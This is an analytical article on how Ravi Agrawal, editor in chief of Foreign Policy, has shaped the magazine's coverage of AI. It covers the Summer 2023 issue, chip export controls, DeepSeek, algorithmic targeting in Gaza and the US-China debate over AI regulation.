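# Ravi Agrawal's editorial direction of Foreign Policy's coverage of AI

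## Ravi Agrawal and how Foreign Policy is edited

Foreign Policy is an American magazine about world affairs, based in Washington and published daily online and quarterly in print. Ravi Agrawal, a former CNN producer and correspondent, has been its editor in chief since November 2020. During his editorship, artificial intelligence became a regular topic in the magazine, which devoted a print issue to it in the summer of 2023. It is harder to establish how much of that coverage reflects Agrawal's own choices, because many people write and edit Foreign Policy and only a small part of what they publish carries his name.

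Samuel Huntington, a Harvard professor, and his friend Warren Demian Manshel founded Foreign Policy in 1970, when the Vietnam War was dividing the country. Huntington had once been a hawk and Manshel was a dove. According to the magazine's *About us*, they wanted to question groupthink about American foreign policy and give a voice to alternatives, and Huntington hoped for a tone "serious but not scholarly, lively but not glib." It was a slim journal until 2000, when it became a glossy magazine while owned by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It now belongs to Graham Holdings, which used to own the Washington Post.

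The size of *Foreign Policy*'s readership depends on what one counts. The World Economic Forum's company profile, *Foreign Policy Group*, puts the total audience at over 6 million people across the website, print magazine, newsletters, events and social media. Circulation was about 35,000 at the end of 2021.

### From CNN to Foreign Policy

Agrawal lived in London until he was four, when his family moved to Calcutta, now Kolkata. Cable television brought CNN and the BBC to India in the early 1990s, which gave him the idea of working in news himself. He arrived at Harvard a few days before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and joined the student newspaper in his first semester. *How I Got My Career in Foreign Policy*, a 2026 interview by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank of which he is a member, covers his early career in much more detail than his official biography.

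CNN hired Agrawal in 2006 to run the teleprompter. He rose to writer and then producer in London, where in 2008 he launched *Connect the World*, a programme that followed the effects of one large story from country to country. He then moved to the United States as a senior producer of *Fareed Zakaria GPS*, CNN's Sunday programme on world affairs. He came to feel that producers mostly package what other journalists have gathered, and he wanted to gather news himself. In 2014 he became CNN's bureau chief in New Delhi, in charge of all its newsgathering from India, according to afaqs!'s *CNN International picks Ravi Agrawal as bureau chief New Delhi*. He stayed about three years.

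His book *India Connected: How the Smartphone Is Transforming the World's Largest Democracy* came out of that posting. Agrawal argues that a phone costing less than a hundred dollars was also the first computer, camera, map and private screen for most Indians who bought one, and that it would change politics, culture, relations between religious communities and the position of women. In 2001 about 20 million Indians were online, 2 percent of the population, because only 2 percent had a personal computer. By 2014 there were 300 million, and Agrawal attributes the whole increase to cheap smartphones. He told CFR that central to the book was watching people who could not read or write speak to their phones in Hindi or Bengali and gain confidence from it. The book follows the technology through the people who took it up and treats the phone as, on the whole, an equalizer. So he had already written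 at length about how a technology changes a society before he had any say over a magazine's coverage of AI.

Agrawal joined Foreign Policy in April 2018 as managing editor, the second post in the newsroom, and told CFR that he had to learn quickly how to edit long magazine pieces and arguments by experts. In November 2020 he replaced Jonathan Tepperman as editor in chief, and Tepperman became editor at large. Daily Excelsior's *Foreign Policy magazine names Ravi Agrawal as its Editor-in-Chief* quotes him at the time on the incoming Biden administration and a world waiting to see how American policy would change, but not on technology.

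### How an editor in chief shapes coverage

At a magazine like Foreign Policy, the editor in chief has the final say over what goes into print. Four times a year, that means choosing a theme, commissioning essays on it, and explaining the choice in a short, signed editor's note. The note is the best evidence of an editor's reasoning because nobody else signs it. Agrawal's author page on the magazine's site, *Ravi Agrawal*, includes what is probably one of these notes, an article illustrated with the cover of the Fall 2024 print issue. In a copy of the page from about that time, the pictures beside the other articles show Donald Trump, Gaza, NATO and the United Nations, and none of them obviously concerns AI.

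Most of what the magazine publishes starts as a proposal from a writer. Editors read the inbox each week, and a piece can go online without having been the editor in chief's idea. The standard format is the "Argument", an expert's point of view on a current event. In its guidelines, Foreign Policy asks contributors to make the stakes clear, consider counterarguments and offer specific solutions to any problem they discuss. Drafts should run under 1,800 words and avoid technical language. Writers must explain why they are the right person for the subject and disclose conflicts of interest, and they may not use AI to write or edit the piece.

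A recent example is Singer (2026), *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, which starts from a debate stuck between people who want full treaties on AI and people who distrust any dialogue with Beijing. Singer finds full treaties too ambitious for now and distrust of all dialogue worse, because an AI model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou. Scott Singer co-directs work on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a credential the magazine prints under the headline. The editors judged that he knew enough to deserve the space, but the opinion is his own.

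Agrawal is the regular host of FP Live, a weekly interview series released on video and as a podcast. Episodes from the spring of 2026 run for roughly 40 to 50 minutes. Subscribers can watch the recording live, and only they can submit questions. Guests in the programme's own listing, Foreign Policy's *FP Live*, range from the president of Finland to historians and economists. Agrawal told CFR that he challenges a head of government over decisions, but tries to learn from a historian. The transcripts therefore need careful reading, because a sharp question to a minister may be a test of the minister's case and not a sign of what Agrawal thinks. His own opinions are easier to find in some of the 2026 episodes, for which Foreign Policy's podcast feed advertises his "read" of the week's news as a separate item.

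Foreign Policy also publishes newsletters on regions such as Africa, China and South Asia, and Agrawal has spoken publicly about starting new ones. Its FP collections are sets of previously published articles on one subject that subscribers can download. In September 2025 the magazine's menu offered two, "The AI Arms Race" and "The Trade Wars". The menu lists no editor for the collections. It is reasonable to assume from Agrawal's job title that he approved them, but this is weaker evidence than a signed note.

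### FP Analytics and the sponsors

FP Analytics, a part of the company, publishes on AI under the Foreign Policy name with no visible connection to Agrawal. In January 2023 it described itself as the magazine's "research and advisory division" and promised to help clients "demonstrate thought leadership." Clients could pay for an issue brief, an interactive website or a crisis simulation, and add an accompanying event. Its past partners included the Gates Foundation, the World Bank, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries.

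It also does work without an outside sponsor, such as the special reports it wrote exclusively for subscribers to FP Insider, then Foreign Policy's top subscription. One covered semiconductors and the rivalry between the United States and China.

At least one sponsor of FP Analytics' work on AI and security, Microsoft, had an interest in the subject because it sells both AI and security software. Microsoft supported *Digital Front Lines*, an FP Analytics project on cyber operations in war that grew out of the Russian invasion of Ukraine. A related Microsoft page, *Defend, attribute, punish deterring cyber warfare in the age of AI*, acknowledges the company's financial support for a special report on how NATO might deter cyberattacks. The report makes recommendations to governments and private industry.

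In the same project FP Analytics calls itself "the independent research division of The FP Group", the parent company. It is unclear whether this means independent of the sponsor, the newsroom or both. The website lists the division under "FP Solutions", next to events, a studio and the page for advertisers, which suggests that the company considers it a business service. Agrawal may have been involved in the reports, but nothing public shows that he was, so the credit for them should go to FP Analytics and its sponsors.

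Agrawal's own programmes involve partnerships too. He hosts *Global Reboot*, a podcast Foreign Policy makes with the Doha Forum, a conference in Qatar. In one episode, Eva Maydell of the European Parliament discusses how to regulate AI. In the spring of 2025, FP Live announced a session on the AI industry's weak points as part of a partnership with the Goldman Sachs Global Institute. The guest was Jared Cohen, the bank's president of global affairs. How much say partners have over subjects and guests is unknown.

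### What Agrawal says he wants from the magazine

The Columbia Journalism Review published *Insider Outsider*, an interview with Agrawal, on August 12, 2026. The title comes from his description of himself, and the interview is the clearest statement of his principles.

Agrawal cares less about a contributor's ideology than about whether the work rests on expertise, lived experience or deep study. He calls the magazine nonpartisan and notes that it criticized both Biden and Trump over the Middle East. Its contributors contradict each other, sometimes within days. On May 7, 2026, Foreign Policy ran "Vladimir Putin Is Much Weaker Than You Think", and on May 12 it ran "Don't Fall for Rumors of Putin's Weakness". Agrawal told CFR that his job is to put out an informed debate and let people form their own opinions. If that is right, readers cannot infer his position on AI from any single essay,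 or even from the majority of them, though he still chooses the range of experts he publishes.

He also objects to filtering stories through Washington. A war between India and Pakistan, he told CJR, is interesting "in and of itself", and an article about it need not end by explaining why it matters to the United States. He gave CFR the example of the 2026 war in Iran. Americans were paying more for petrol, but their country is the world's largest producer of crude oil. Asian importers, meanwhile, were rationing cooking oil, and Pakistan and the Philippines had gone to a four-day working week. He thinks Americans should know this because their taxes pay for the decisions.

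Foreign Policy's international focus also has a commercial reason, since about half of its subscribers live outside the United States, largely in countries where English is widely read, such as India, Canada, Britain, Australia, Singapore and Germany. Since becoming editor, Agrawal has added newsletters on Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, and he wants writers who live in the places they cover. He concedes that some of the usual criticism of Western media may also apply to Foreign Policy.

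Agrawal calls the subscription "fairly expensive". He told CJR that the price lets the magazine avoid relying on advertising, or on traffic that depends on big technology companies' algorithms. This may well be true of the newsroom's ambitions, but the rest of the group sells advertising and has taken Microsoft's money for research. He also admitted to CFR that a strict paywall risks creating a closed ecosystem, and in March 2026 the magazine opened its Iran coverage to everyone for 48 hours.

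Neither interview, as published, discusses AI coverage, so applying these principles to AI is an inference. They suggest that the magazine would run a good deal about countries that buy AI from others, and would include disagreement among specialists over what Washington should do.

### Why chips make AI a matter between states

A foreign affairs magazine approaches AI through hardware. An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. To train it, a company feeds it vast amounts of text and other data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers until the answers improve. The finished model must then do further calculations for every answer it gives. Compute is the processing power needed for both training and answering. It comes from advanced chips, and a leading company needs enough of them to fill whole data centers.

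Very few firms can make the most advanced AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs many of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with authority over one of these steps can slow a rival country's AI much more easily than by trying to stop the spread of ideas or trained engineers. TSMC's role also makes Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, even more important to both China and the United States. When Agrawal interviewed Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, for Foreign Policy in late 2024, they discussed who would make the best semiconductors and who would control their supply chains.

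The main tool is export controls, which are government limits on selling goods abroad, here mostly American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Biden administration introduced the broad version in October 2022, and Washington has revised the rules several times since. The arguments about them are practical. Smugglers can move chips through third countries, and a Chinese firm that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has a reason to buy Huawei's, even if it would prefer Nvidia's, which helps Huawei improve. Foreign Policy ran headlines on both problems in 2025.

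Open-weight models complicate export controls on chips. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run or adapt them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has released its best-known models this way. Nobody can recall these files once people around the world have downloaded them, so they are harder to control than chips, which customs officers can stop at a border. A country that downloads a model skips the most expensive part of making one, though it still needs chips, because running a large model for millions of users takes plenty of compute.

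At an event summarized by Harvard's Belfer Center, a speaker named Horowitz argued that the AI contest between the United States and China will depend on whose models the countries of the Global South adopt. He said many of those countries fear relying on foreign AI and are building their own data centers. But those data centers still need chips, and the most advanced ones usually come from American suppliers and are subject to American export rules.

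## The 2023 print issue "The Scramble for AI"

Foreign Policy devoted its Summer 2023 print issue to AI, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The cover, which a blog reproduced under the title *Foreign Policy Summer Edition* (2023), shows a glowing figure rising out of a heap of machinery and semiconductors. It advertises Paul Scharre, Stanley McChrystal, Alondra Nelson and others "on the dawn of a new age in geopolitics."

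### The editor's note

Foreign Policy also emailed the editor's note to readers. The note is written on behalf of "the Foreign Policy team", but Agrawal presumably wrote it, since introducing an issue is the editor in chief's job. It is the closest thing to a statement from him of why AI belongs in a magazine about world affairs.

People had talked much more about AI and jobs than about AI and foreign policy. Agrawal expected that to change because the most advanced models need vast amounts of compute, and a handful of companies and countries control the market for the most advanced chips that supply it. A contest over AI is therefore also a contest over chips. Taiwan makes nearly 90 percent of the world's high-end chips, so that contest is tied to the dispute between the United States and China over Taiwan. Agrawal adds that semiconductors were already shaping wars, cyberattacks and alliances.

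Most of this argument is sound, but two of its steps are weaker than they look. Semiconductors are in missiles, cars and telephones as well as data centers, so their role in wars and alliances is not always evidence about AI. China also claimed Taiwan decades before the island made any advanced chips, though Agrawal allows for this by writing that the disagreement is intractable only "in part" because of chips.

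Agrawal calls the issue an "early attempt" to understand how AI is shaping geopolitics. It was early for a whole print issue, but magazines had already covered the subject. In April, the rival magazine Foreign Affairs (2023) had published an article by Scharre on the AI race. By early June, Foreign Policy had published articles by Bhaskar Chakravorti on the power of the big technology companies, Howard French on humility in the face of AI, and Rishi Iyengar on the race to regulate it.

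In introducing the essays, Agrawal raises the risks that AI could divide the world into haves and have-nots, cause a catastrophic accident between the United States and China, or be used for war planning by the wrong people. He then turns to ethics and safeguards. The outside contributors he introduces all work in the United States, so none writes from one of the likely have-nots. This is in tension with his later objection to seeing every story from Washington's perspective.

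### Who will have AI, and who will control it

Scharre wrote the lead essay, *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming* (2023). He is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and previously worked on autonomous weapons policy in the office of the US secretary of defense. His book *Four Battlegrounds* covers the same competition.

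Scharre begins with the idea that new technologies can change the balance of power in different ways. Nuclear weapons split the world between a few countries that had them and many that did not. The Industrial Revolution let Europe pull ahead and then colonize much of the world. Smartphones spread almost everywhere, a subject Agrawal had written a book about. Until recently AI had spread easily too, because anyone could find open-source models online. Large models such as ChatGPT changed this, since only big technology companies could afford the hardware to train them. Scharre leaves open whether AI will end up concentrated like nuclear weapons or widespread like phones. He is much firmer about safety, and writes of the best models of the time that "no one knows how to reliably make them safe."

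If the most powerful models are both unsafe and very expensive, a few companies decide who gets them and on what terms. These companies are the gatekeepers in Scharre's title, and he wants governments to catch up with them. Scharre told Agrawal in an interview, presented in Foreign Policy's *What AI Means for Global Power*, that the way to control the spread of AI models is through access to hardware, much as the world had managed the spread of nuclear weapons. This extends the reasoning behind export controls from slowing one rival to deciding who can train a leading model at all.

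The editor's note makes this simpler and more certain. Agrawal writes that Scharre likens the race for AI to the nuclear race, says that competition will create haves and have-nots, and promises subscribers a strategy for winning the race and regulating it. He leaves out the possibility that AI might spread like the smartphone and the warning that nobody knows how to make the models safe. A few months earlier, Scharre had preferred another comparison, telling Iyengar (2023) in Foreign Policy's *Who's Winning the AI Race?* that the Industrial Revolution was "a more helpful paradigm" because AI was advancing together with data, mobile devices and wireless networks, each supporting the others. The choice affects policy because a government thinking of the bomb will guard the scarce ingredient, while one thinking of the Industrial Revolution will worry more about whether its own economy is using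 the technology.

The main difficulty with controlling hardware is that training gets cheaper. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* reports that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving roughly every 15 months. Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, took fewer than 400 chips and two months to train, at an estimated cost of under $1 million, and plenty of people knew how to train such models. The paper bears directly on Scharre's proposal, though it was not written in reply to him. Falling costs mostly undermine the hope of keeping any particular level of ability out of reach permanently. They are less of a problem for the more modest aim of delaying rivals at the frontier, where the biggest models still needed more chips than most countries or companies could buy. DeepSeek's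 success later reopened the question of whether hardware controls could achieve that delay.

Scharre himself has described a second problem, which is that a trained model is software and so is much easier to move than a nuclear weapon. He told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that "all it takes is one person to leak the model." After a leak, chip controls can only limit how widely the recipients run it. The same article raises a doubt about international inspection. Countries have a reason to accept nuclear arms control because the International Atomic Energy Agency helps them build nuclear energy industries, which are expensive and need specialist knowledge. It is unclear what an AI agency could offer that countries could not get from the market.

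Agrawal interviewed Scharre on FP Live on July 14, 2023, for about 48 minutes. The notes for the podcast version, Foreign Policy's *The Scramble for AI* (2023), suggested that whoever controls high-end chips "and the critical metals behind them" might win the race. The questions announced beforehand were who will win, what the race means for critical minerals and mining, and how it will affect trade, sanctions and competition between the great powers. The event page also included the question of whether the United States was then a leader in AI. None of these questions concerns unsafe models, the subject Scharre addresses most bluntly in his essay. But they were advertising for the interview and do not show how hard Agrawal pressed him on any point, or whether safety came up.

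### Accidents between the United States and China

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, which used to own Foreign Policy, object to framing AI as a race. They argue that whether the United States will stay ahead of China may be the wrong question, and that policymakers should ask how the United States, in its dealings with China, can make catastrophic AI accidents less likely.

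A country can be well ahead in AI and still have such an accident. Toni Erskine and Steven Miller, two scholars of international relations, describe how one could happen in *Computer says, "war"* (2026), their introduction to a set of articles on AI and the decision to go to war. Uncrewed vehicles from two countries, under water or in the air, might react to each other in ways neither government intended and escalate a confrontation. An automated response to a cyberattack might do the same. Having the better machine would not help much if the other side mistakenly believed that a commander had ordered its actions.

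One answer from people who put the race above everything else came at a later congressional hearing, reported in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, said that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably win the 21st century as well as the AI race. He named compute as the most important input. If he is right, even a small delay for safety could do serious strategic harm.

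The two positions are compatible up to a point. A hotline or an agreed procedure for encounters at sea need not slow anyone's research, and Alperovitch could support both without giving up his view of the stakes. The positions conflict over measures that take time, such as longer testing before a military deploys a system. Whether the delay is justified depends on how much a lead is worth and how likely an accident is, and nobody could measure either very well in 2023. Alperovitch's remark about the century is a sweeping forecast. Cuéllar and Sheehan's position depends on Chinese officials being willing to work on the problem too.

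Placing their essay after Scharre's gave readers a disagreement, at least over emphasis. The issue's title and lead essay are about a race, but the second essay argues that winning may be the wrong thing to think about.

### Machine prediction in war planning

McChrystal, the retired general who led US forces in Afghanistan, wrote "AI Has Entered the Situation Room" with Anshu Roy. They describe machines that take in enormous amounts of data and predict what will happen on the battlefield. They argue that governments can now see events with unprecedented clarity, but will benefit only if they change how they make foreign policy.

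Agrawal introduces Roy as an "AI expert" and tells readers that this is no longer hypothetical, because "their systems are already in use." Roy was selling such a system. According to *Anshu Roy*, his author page on the national security law site Just Security, he is the founder and chief executive of Rhombus Power and the architect of Guardian, an AI platform that several government agencies use. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank on technology and security, praised the company's "AI-powered decision support" when Rhombus became the top sponsor of its AI exhibition. On that occasion, Roy spoke of "Sputnik stakes" in the competition with China.

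So Roy stood to gain if governments believed the essay. The note mentions neither Rhombus nor Guardian, so anyone who read only the note would have taken him for an independent specialist. Foreign Policy prints contributors' credentials with their articles and asks them to disclose conflicts of interest, so that information would usually appear with the essay. McChrystal's position is less clear. He had earlier discussed AI and counterinsurgency with Roy on a podcast that Small Wars Journal listed, which shows that they were associates but not that he had money in the company.

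Erskine and Miller cite the essay when they write that Rhombus has reportedly tested its systems on predicting an adversary's military aggression. This is weak corroboration, because the head of Rhombus wrote the essay. The essay may be right, but judging how well the predictions work would require a record of them, including the false alarms, from someone other than the company.

Erskine and Miller explain why even accurate systems could cause trouble. These systems make predictions about new cases from correlations in large quantities of past data. People tend to accept a computer's output, a habit known as automation bias, and they defer to it even more if they believe that the machine has reasoned its way to an answer. A leader might then approve a war because of a statistical prediction and feel less responsible for the decision. Keeping a human in charge, the usual safeguard, does not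 solve this if the human has stopped questioning the output. Agrawal asks how to make sure that the right actors use AI in war planning in the right way, and this is harder when a well-meaning government has a good system but trusts it too much.

When the essay appeared, several of the biggest AI companies still ruled out much military work, which left the field more open to specialist contractors like Rhombus. OpenAI kept a general ban on military and warfare uses until January 2024, and Google's principles excluded AI for weapons until February 2025.

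### Rules for AI, and a test of ChatGPT

Nelson had led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under Biden and overseen its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a list of protections with no legal force. Agrawal interviewed her on FP Live before the issue came out, and the podcast appeared on June 2 as *Is AI Out of Control?* (2023). Her contribution to the issue, "How to Regulate AI", probably derives from that interview, since her institute's notice of the interview has the same title. If so, Agrawal contributed to this part of the issue as an interviewer as well as an editor.

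Foreign Policy opened its introduction to the interview with the risk of extinction, which the summary of Scharre's essay does not mention. It cited a statement, just signed by hundreds of AI executives and researchers, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The magazine asked why the signatories didn't just stop if they were so worried, and answered by comparing them to the scientists who built the nuclear bomb, who did not stop until they had perfected it. It then asked who should write the rules, who should police them, how they would fit with existing laws, and how to account for differences between countries and cultures.

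Nelson told Agrawal that the decision is "really up to government and to lawmakers", not the companies, in an answer quoted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How to Regulate AI*. She wanted lawmakers to listen to their constituents and to civil society. She also said that the United States must find ways to work with China on the risks, which puts her closer to Cuéllar and Sheehan than to anyone who sees only a race. Agrawal sums up her principle as applying the rules of the real world online and beyond. For example, a bank that uses AI to turn down loan applications would still have to obey the laws against discrimination in lending, and could not blame the software for breaking them.

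This works best where the law already covers what someone uses AI to do, and is harder with general-purpose models. *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter article on American AI policy, argues that existing laws often cover particular uses, but that increasingly powerful systems also call for guardrails on the underlying model and its developer. The same model can write a student's homework and help a criminal, and a law about homework or fraud does not specify what the developer must test before release. Nelson could accept much of this, since she was asking lawmakers to set boundaries and had never claimed that existing laws would be enough.

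The argument was still going two years later. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a debate between those who would regulate how AI is used, to leave developers free to experiment, and those who would regulate the models. The paper proposes regulating the large companies that build the most advanced systems. Dean Ball later joined the office that Nelson had led.

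The issue also has a lighter piece, "Can ChatGPT Explain Geopolitics?", by Sasha Polakow-Suransky. Readers could compare an essay by ChatGPT with one by a bright student and guess which was which, and the magazine then pointed out the signs that identified ChatGPT's. The exercise is a good way to get readers to look closely at the technology, but a single comparison cannot separate a model's habits from the effects of one prompt or one student's style. Agrawal joked that the signs would hold only until the next version of GPT. *AI versus Students* (De Maio, Kabalaki and colleagues, 2024) later took up the question more systematically, studying ChatGPT's effect on position papers for Model United Nations, an exercise in which students play diplomats and have to research a country's policies and set them out concisely.

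### How people received the issue

Most of the traceable attention to the issue came from people with a stake in it. CNAS posted an extract from Scharre's essay on June 19, 2023. A month later it released his conversation with Agrawal, *The Scramble for AI*, as a bonus episode of its podcast, Brussels Sprouts, and described this as a collaboration with the magazine. Nelson's institute also publicized her interview and sent readers to Foreign Policy to watch it. Think tanks and research institutes routinely promote their staff's work this way. The publicity will have brought the pieces more readers, but it is weak evidence of what those readers thought of them.

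The magazine returned to the summer issue in December, in *The Year Policymakers Woke Up to AI* (2023). Iyengar wrote that the conversation about AI had quickly moved from the industry to geopolitics and which countries would come out ahead. He called the issue "an early attempt to understand those debates", nearly the same words as the editor's note, and recalled Scharre's argument that governments had to get involved as big companies made AI models more powerful. Foreign Policy was describing its own work, and six months was far too short to settle Scharre's central question of whether AI would concentrate power or spread.

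Independent responses are much harder to find. In one clear case, from January 2026, outside scholars Erskine and Miller cited McChrystal and Roy's article from the issue, but for a fact about Rhombus rather than for its argument about foreign policy. No letters to the editor or published replies to the four main essays have been found.

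## AI coverage from 2024 to 2026

After the summer of 2023, AI did not return as the cover theme of any issue whose theme is known. Foreign Policy's *Editor's Note*, the magazine's list of its editor's letters, includes an issue on alliances in the fall of 2023 and one on India in the spring of 2024. The other 2024 issues covered the American election, Europe and advice for the next president. The next three covers were "Trump World", "Billionaire Rule" and "The Historical Presidency" (Foreign Policy, 2025). "The End of Development", on the decline of foreign aid, followed in the fall of 2025, and "The World After Trump" in March 2026. The themes of the Winter, Summer and Fall 2026 issues are uncertain, so AI may have been on one of those covers.

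The magazine continued to cover AI online and by email, often in China Brief, a weekly newsletter by James Palmer, one of its deputy editors. Personal Learnings' *Foreign Policy*, a private index of more than a thousand of the magazine's emails from August 2024 to June 2026, marks 114 as worth keeping. Only four of those have titles about AI, AI companies or chips, and Palmer wrote all four. The selection reflects one compiler's taste, so it is at best a rough guide to the magazine's coverage.

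### Agrawal's note for Spring 2026

Foreign Policy's *Out now* (2026), Agrawal's signed email note for the issue "The World After Trump", does not mention AI, chips or compute. He writes that the United States has changed course for a generation and that the issue tries to imagine where the new course leads. Hal Brands's lead essay sets out three scenarios for the world in ten years: a new cold war, a division into regional empires, or a general collapse into anarchy.

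The technology in the note is energy technology. Agrawal introduces the historian Nils Gilman's argument that the world is splitting into petrostates, which include the United States and Russia, and "electrostates" led by China, which is betting on solar panels and batteries. He also mentions Suzanne Nossel's hope of putting the United States back at the forefront of innovation. In 2023 he had written that a contest over AI was a contest over chips, and so over Taiwan, but his 2026 introduction to an issue about the next world order does not mention that contest.

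The omission of AI is odd for a set of forecasts published in 2026. But an editor's note has to introduce the issue's essays, so the omission is better evidence of what Agrawal chose to print that spring than of how important he thinks AI is. The index's summaries of his notes for "Billionaire Rule" and "The End of Development" don't mention AI either, though they look machine-written and may be incomplete.

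### Algorithmic targeting in Gaza

Around May 2, 2024, the first article on Foreign Policy's home page was "When AI Decides Who Lives and Dies," about software that helps an army decide whom to kill. Its subtitle gives the argument: "The Israeli military's algorithmic targeting has created dangerous new precedents." The year before, by contrast, McChrystal and Roy had presented military AI as a way for governments to see events more clearly.

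In algorithmic targeting, software searches large amounts of data, such as phone records and surveillance images, for people or buildings that resemble known military targets. Officers then decide whether to attack. The software can produce possible targets much faster than human analysts, which leaves less time to check each one. The worry about precedent is that other armies will copy a method if the first army to use it on a large scale faces no consequences.

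Later that year, Human Rights Watch (2024) published evidence of one way that bad data can get people killed. It examined a tool that used signals from mobile phone towers to estimate how many civilians remained in each part of Gaza. Many people could not charge their phones because Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza and the only power station had run out of fuel. The fighting had also badly damaged the telephone network. A crowded neighborhood could therefore look empty, and a commander might conclude that it was safe to attack. Human Rights Watch learned some of this from data that the Israeli military had posted online, apparently by mistake. The tool counted civilians and did not pick targets, so this evidence supports the article's concern about relying on software more than its specific claim about targeting.

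People alone made other decisions, including how many civilian deaths to accept for each target. The NZ Herald cited Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, as saying that the army had come to accept about 15 civilian deaths for one low-level Hamas member and far more for a senior one. The New York Times put the figure for low-level members at 20. When software finds more low-level members, an army has more occasions to apply such a limit.

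The Israeli military says its assessments of civilian harm follow the law of armed conflict, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions. Defenders of the technology add that a small country with powerful enemies needs it. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the paper that "technological superiority is what keeps Israel safe." That is a good reason for Israel to have advanced systems, but it does not answer the objection to a high limit on civilian deaths or to using phone data from a place without electricity. The military's reply does address that objection, but outsiders cannot check it without seeing the assessments.

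### DeepSeek and the race with China

In late January 2025, news of a powerful model from DeepSeek took $1 trillion off the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by American technology companies, in a single day. Nvidia alone lost nearly $600 billion. Many commentators called it a Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957 and set off the space race. Palmer disagreed in a newsletter that Foreign Policy published online as *DeepSeek Doesn't Signal an AI Space Race* (2025).

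Palmer thought people were drawing conclusions from a misleading figure. The reported $5.5 million covered only the final training run, as DeepSeek had made clear, and left out research, equipment and salaries. He also thought it was too early to say that export controls had failed. DeepSeek had trained its model on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to get around the controls of October 2022. Washington restricted those chips too at the end of 2023, but that was too late to affect this model. Palmer is right that DeepSeek's success was poor evidence against the later controls, though by the same reasoning it was no evidence that they worked.

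Fareed Zakaria, whose CNN programme Agrawal once helped to produce, took the opposite view. In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, he called the episode in some ways a much bigger deal than the original. Few people in 1957 thought that the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's, whereas DeepSeek was a private company. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, took a middle position. In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, it agreed with Palmer that this was no Sputnik moment, but pointed out that three other Chinese labs announced models at about the same time and claimed to match OpenAI's o1. It suspected that the government had coordinated the releases. A rush to finish before the Lunar New Year holiday would explain the timing just as well, though progress at four labs is still harder to dismiss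 than progress at one.

Palmer expected American officials to use DeepSeek as a reason for wider controls, with Nvidia's H200 chip a likely target. He was right at first. Foreign Policy's December 2025 article "How Profit Beat Out Geopolitics in the AI Race" reported that the Trump administration had tightened controls on Nvidia's sales to China, but that its AI adviser, David Sacks, had then helped arrange huge sales of advanced chips abroad. By the end of the year the administration had also approved exports of the H200 to China.

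In September 2025, Palmer (2025) went further in *China Brief*, rejecting the common belief that AI was the most important area of the technology race with China to win. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, had made that claim and called for an AI effort like the Manhattan Project. Palmer wrote that AI was the only major field in which the United States was still slightly ahead, and he thought bigger changes were happening elsewhere. China had invested more than $220 billion in clean energy abroad since 2022, more than the inflation-adjusted cost of the Marshall Plan. In the first half of 2025 it installed 256 gigawatts of solar capacity, compared with 21 in the United States. It was also pulling ahead in biotechnology.

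Palmer argues that China hawks talked mostly about AI chiefly because it was one of the few sciences the White House was not attacking. He adds that AI money was flowing through Washington just as think tanks were losing federal grants. AI also suits a hawkish story because the United States is strong in software and Taiwan, a friendly island under threat from China, makes the chips. Catching up in clean energy, by contrast, would require vast spending and a political consensus that hardly seemed possible.

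Palmer's claim that AI was better known for its promises than its achievements is now outdated, because AI systems became far more capable in the following year. His figures on solar power do not depend on that claim. A harder problem for his argument is that AI that speeds up research could also help whoever has it in batteries and medicine, so the fields are not separate. His claim about money has some support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names technology leaders, investors and foundations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's view of the race, including the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and research centers funded by Open Philanthropy. But this influence came before Trump's cuts to federal grants, so the cuts can explain only why the talk continued.

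In the month that Palmer's article appeared, the magazine was selling subscribers a collection called *The AI Arms Race*. The sales text describes the United States and China as "escalating their intense battle for AI supremacy" and power as already shifting. The magazine was thus summarizing its AI coverage as a race just after Palmer, a deputy editor, had argued that Washington was too attached to that idea. The collection may well include articles that question it, and sales copy is a poor guide to an editor's opinions.

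### What spread and what stayed concentrated

Scharre had asked whether AI would concentrate or spread. By late 2026 models had spread, but compute was concentrated. The best open-weight models came from Chinese companies and were some months behind the leading American ones, so a ministry or a bank almost anywhere could download a model that would have been among the most advanced not long before.

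Compute had spread much less. An article in Foreign Affairs estimates that American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 percent. The gatekeepers Scharre described therefore still controlled access to the frontier, but they could not stop others from soon reaching a given level of ability.

Even that depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) discusses reports that China was considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models. Foreign users would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind. Chinese export decisions could then matter as much as American export rules to countries that buy or borrow their AI.

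### Regulation and talks with China in 2026

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping were due to meet in Washington on September 24, 2026. On September 8, the magazine published Scott Singer's case for cooperation without a grand bargain. Singer also warns that if the two sides settle only what they can agree on today, they might lock themselves into rules that soon become obsolete.

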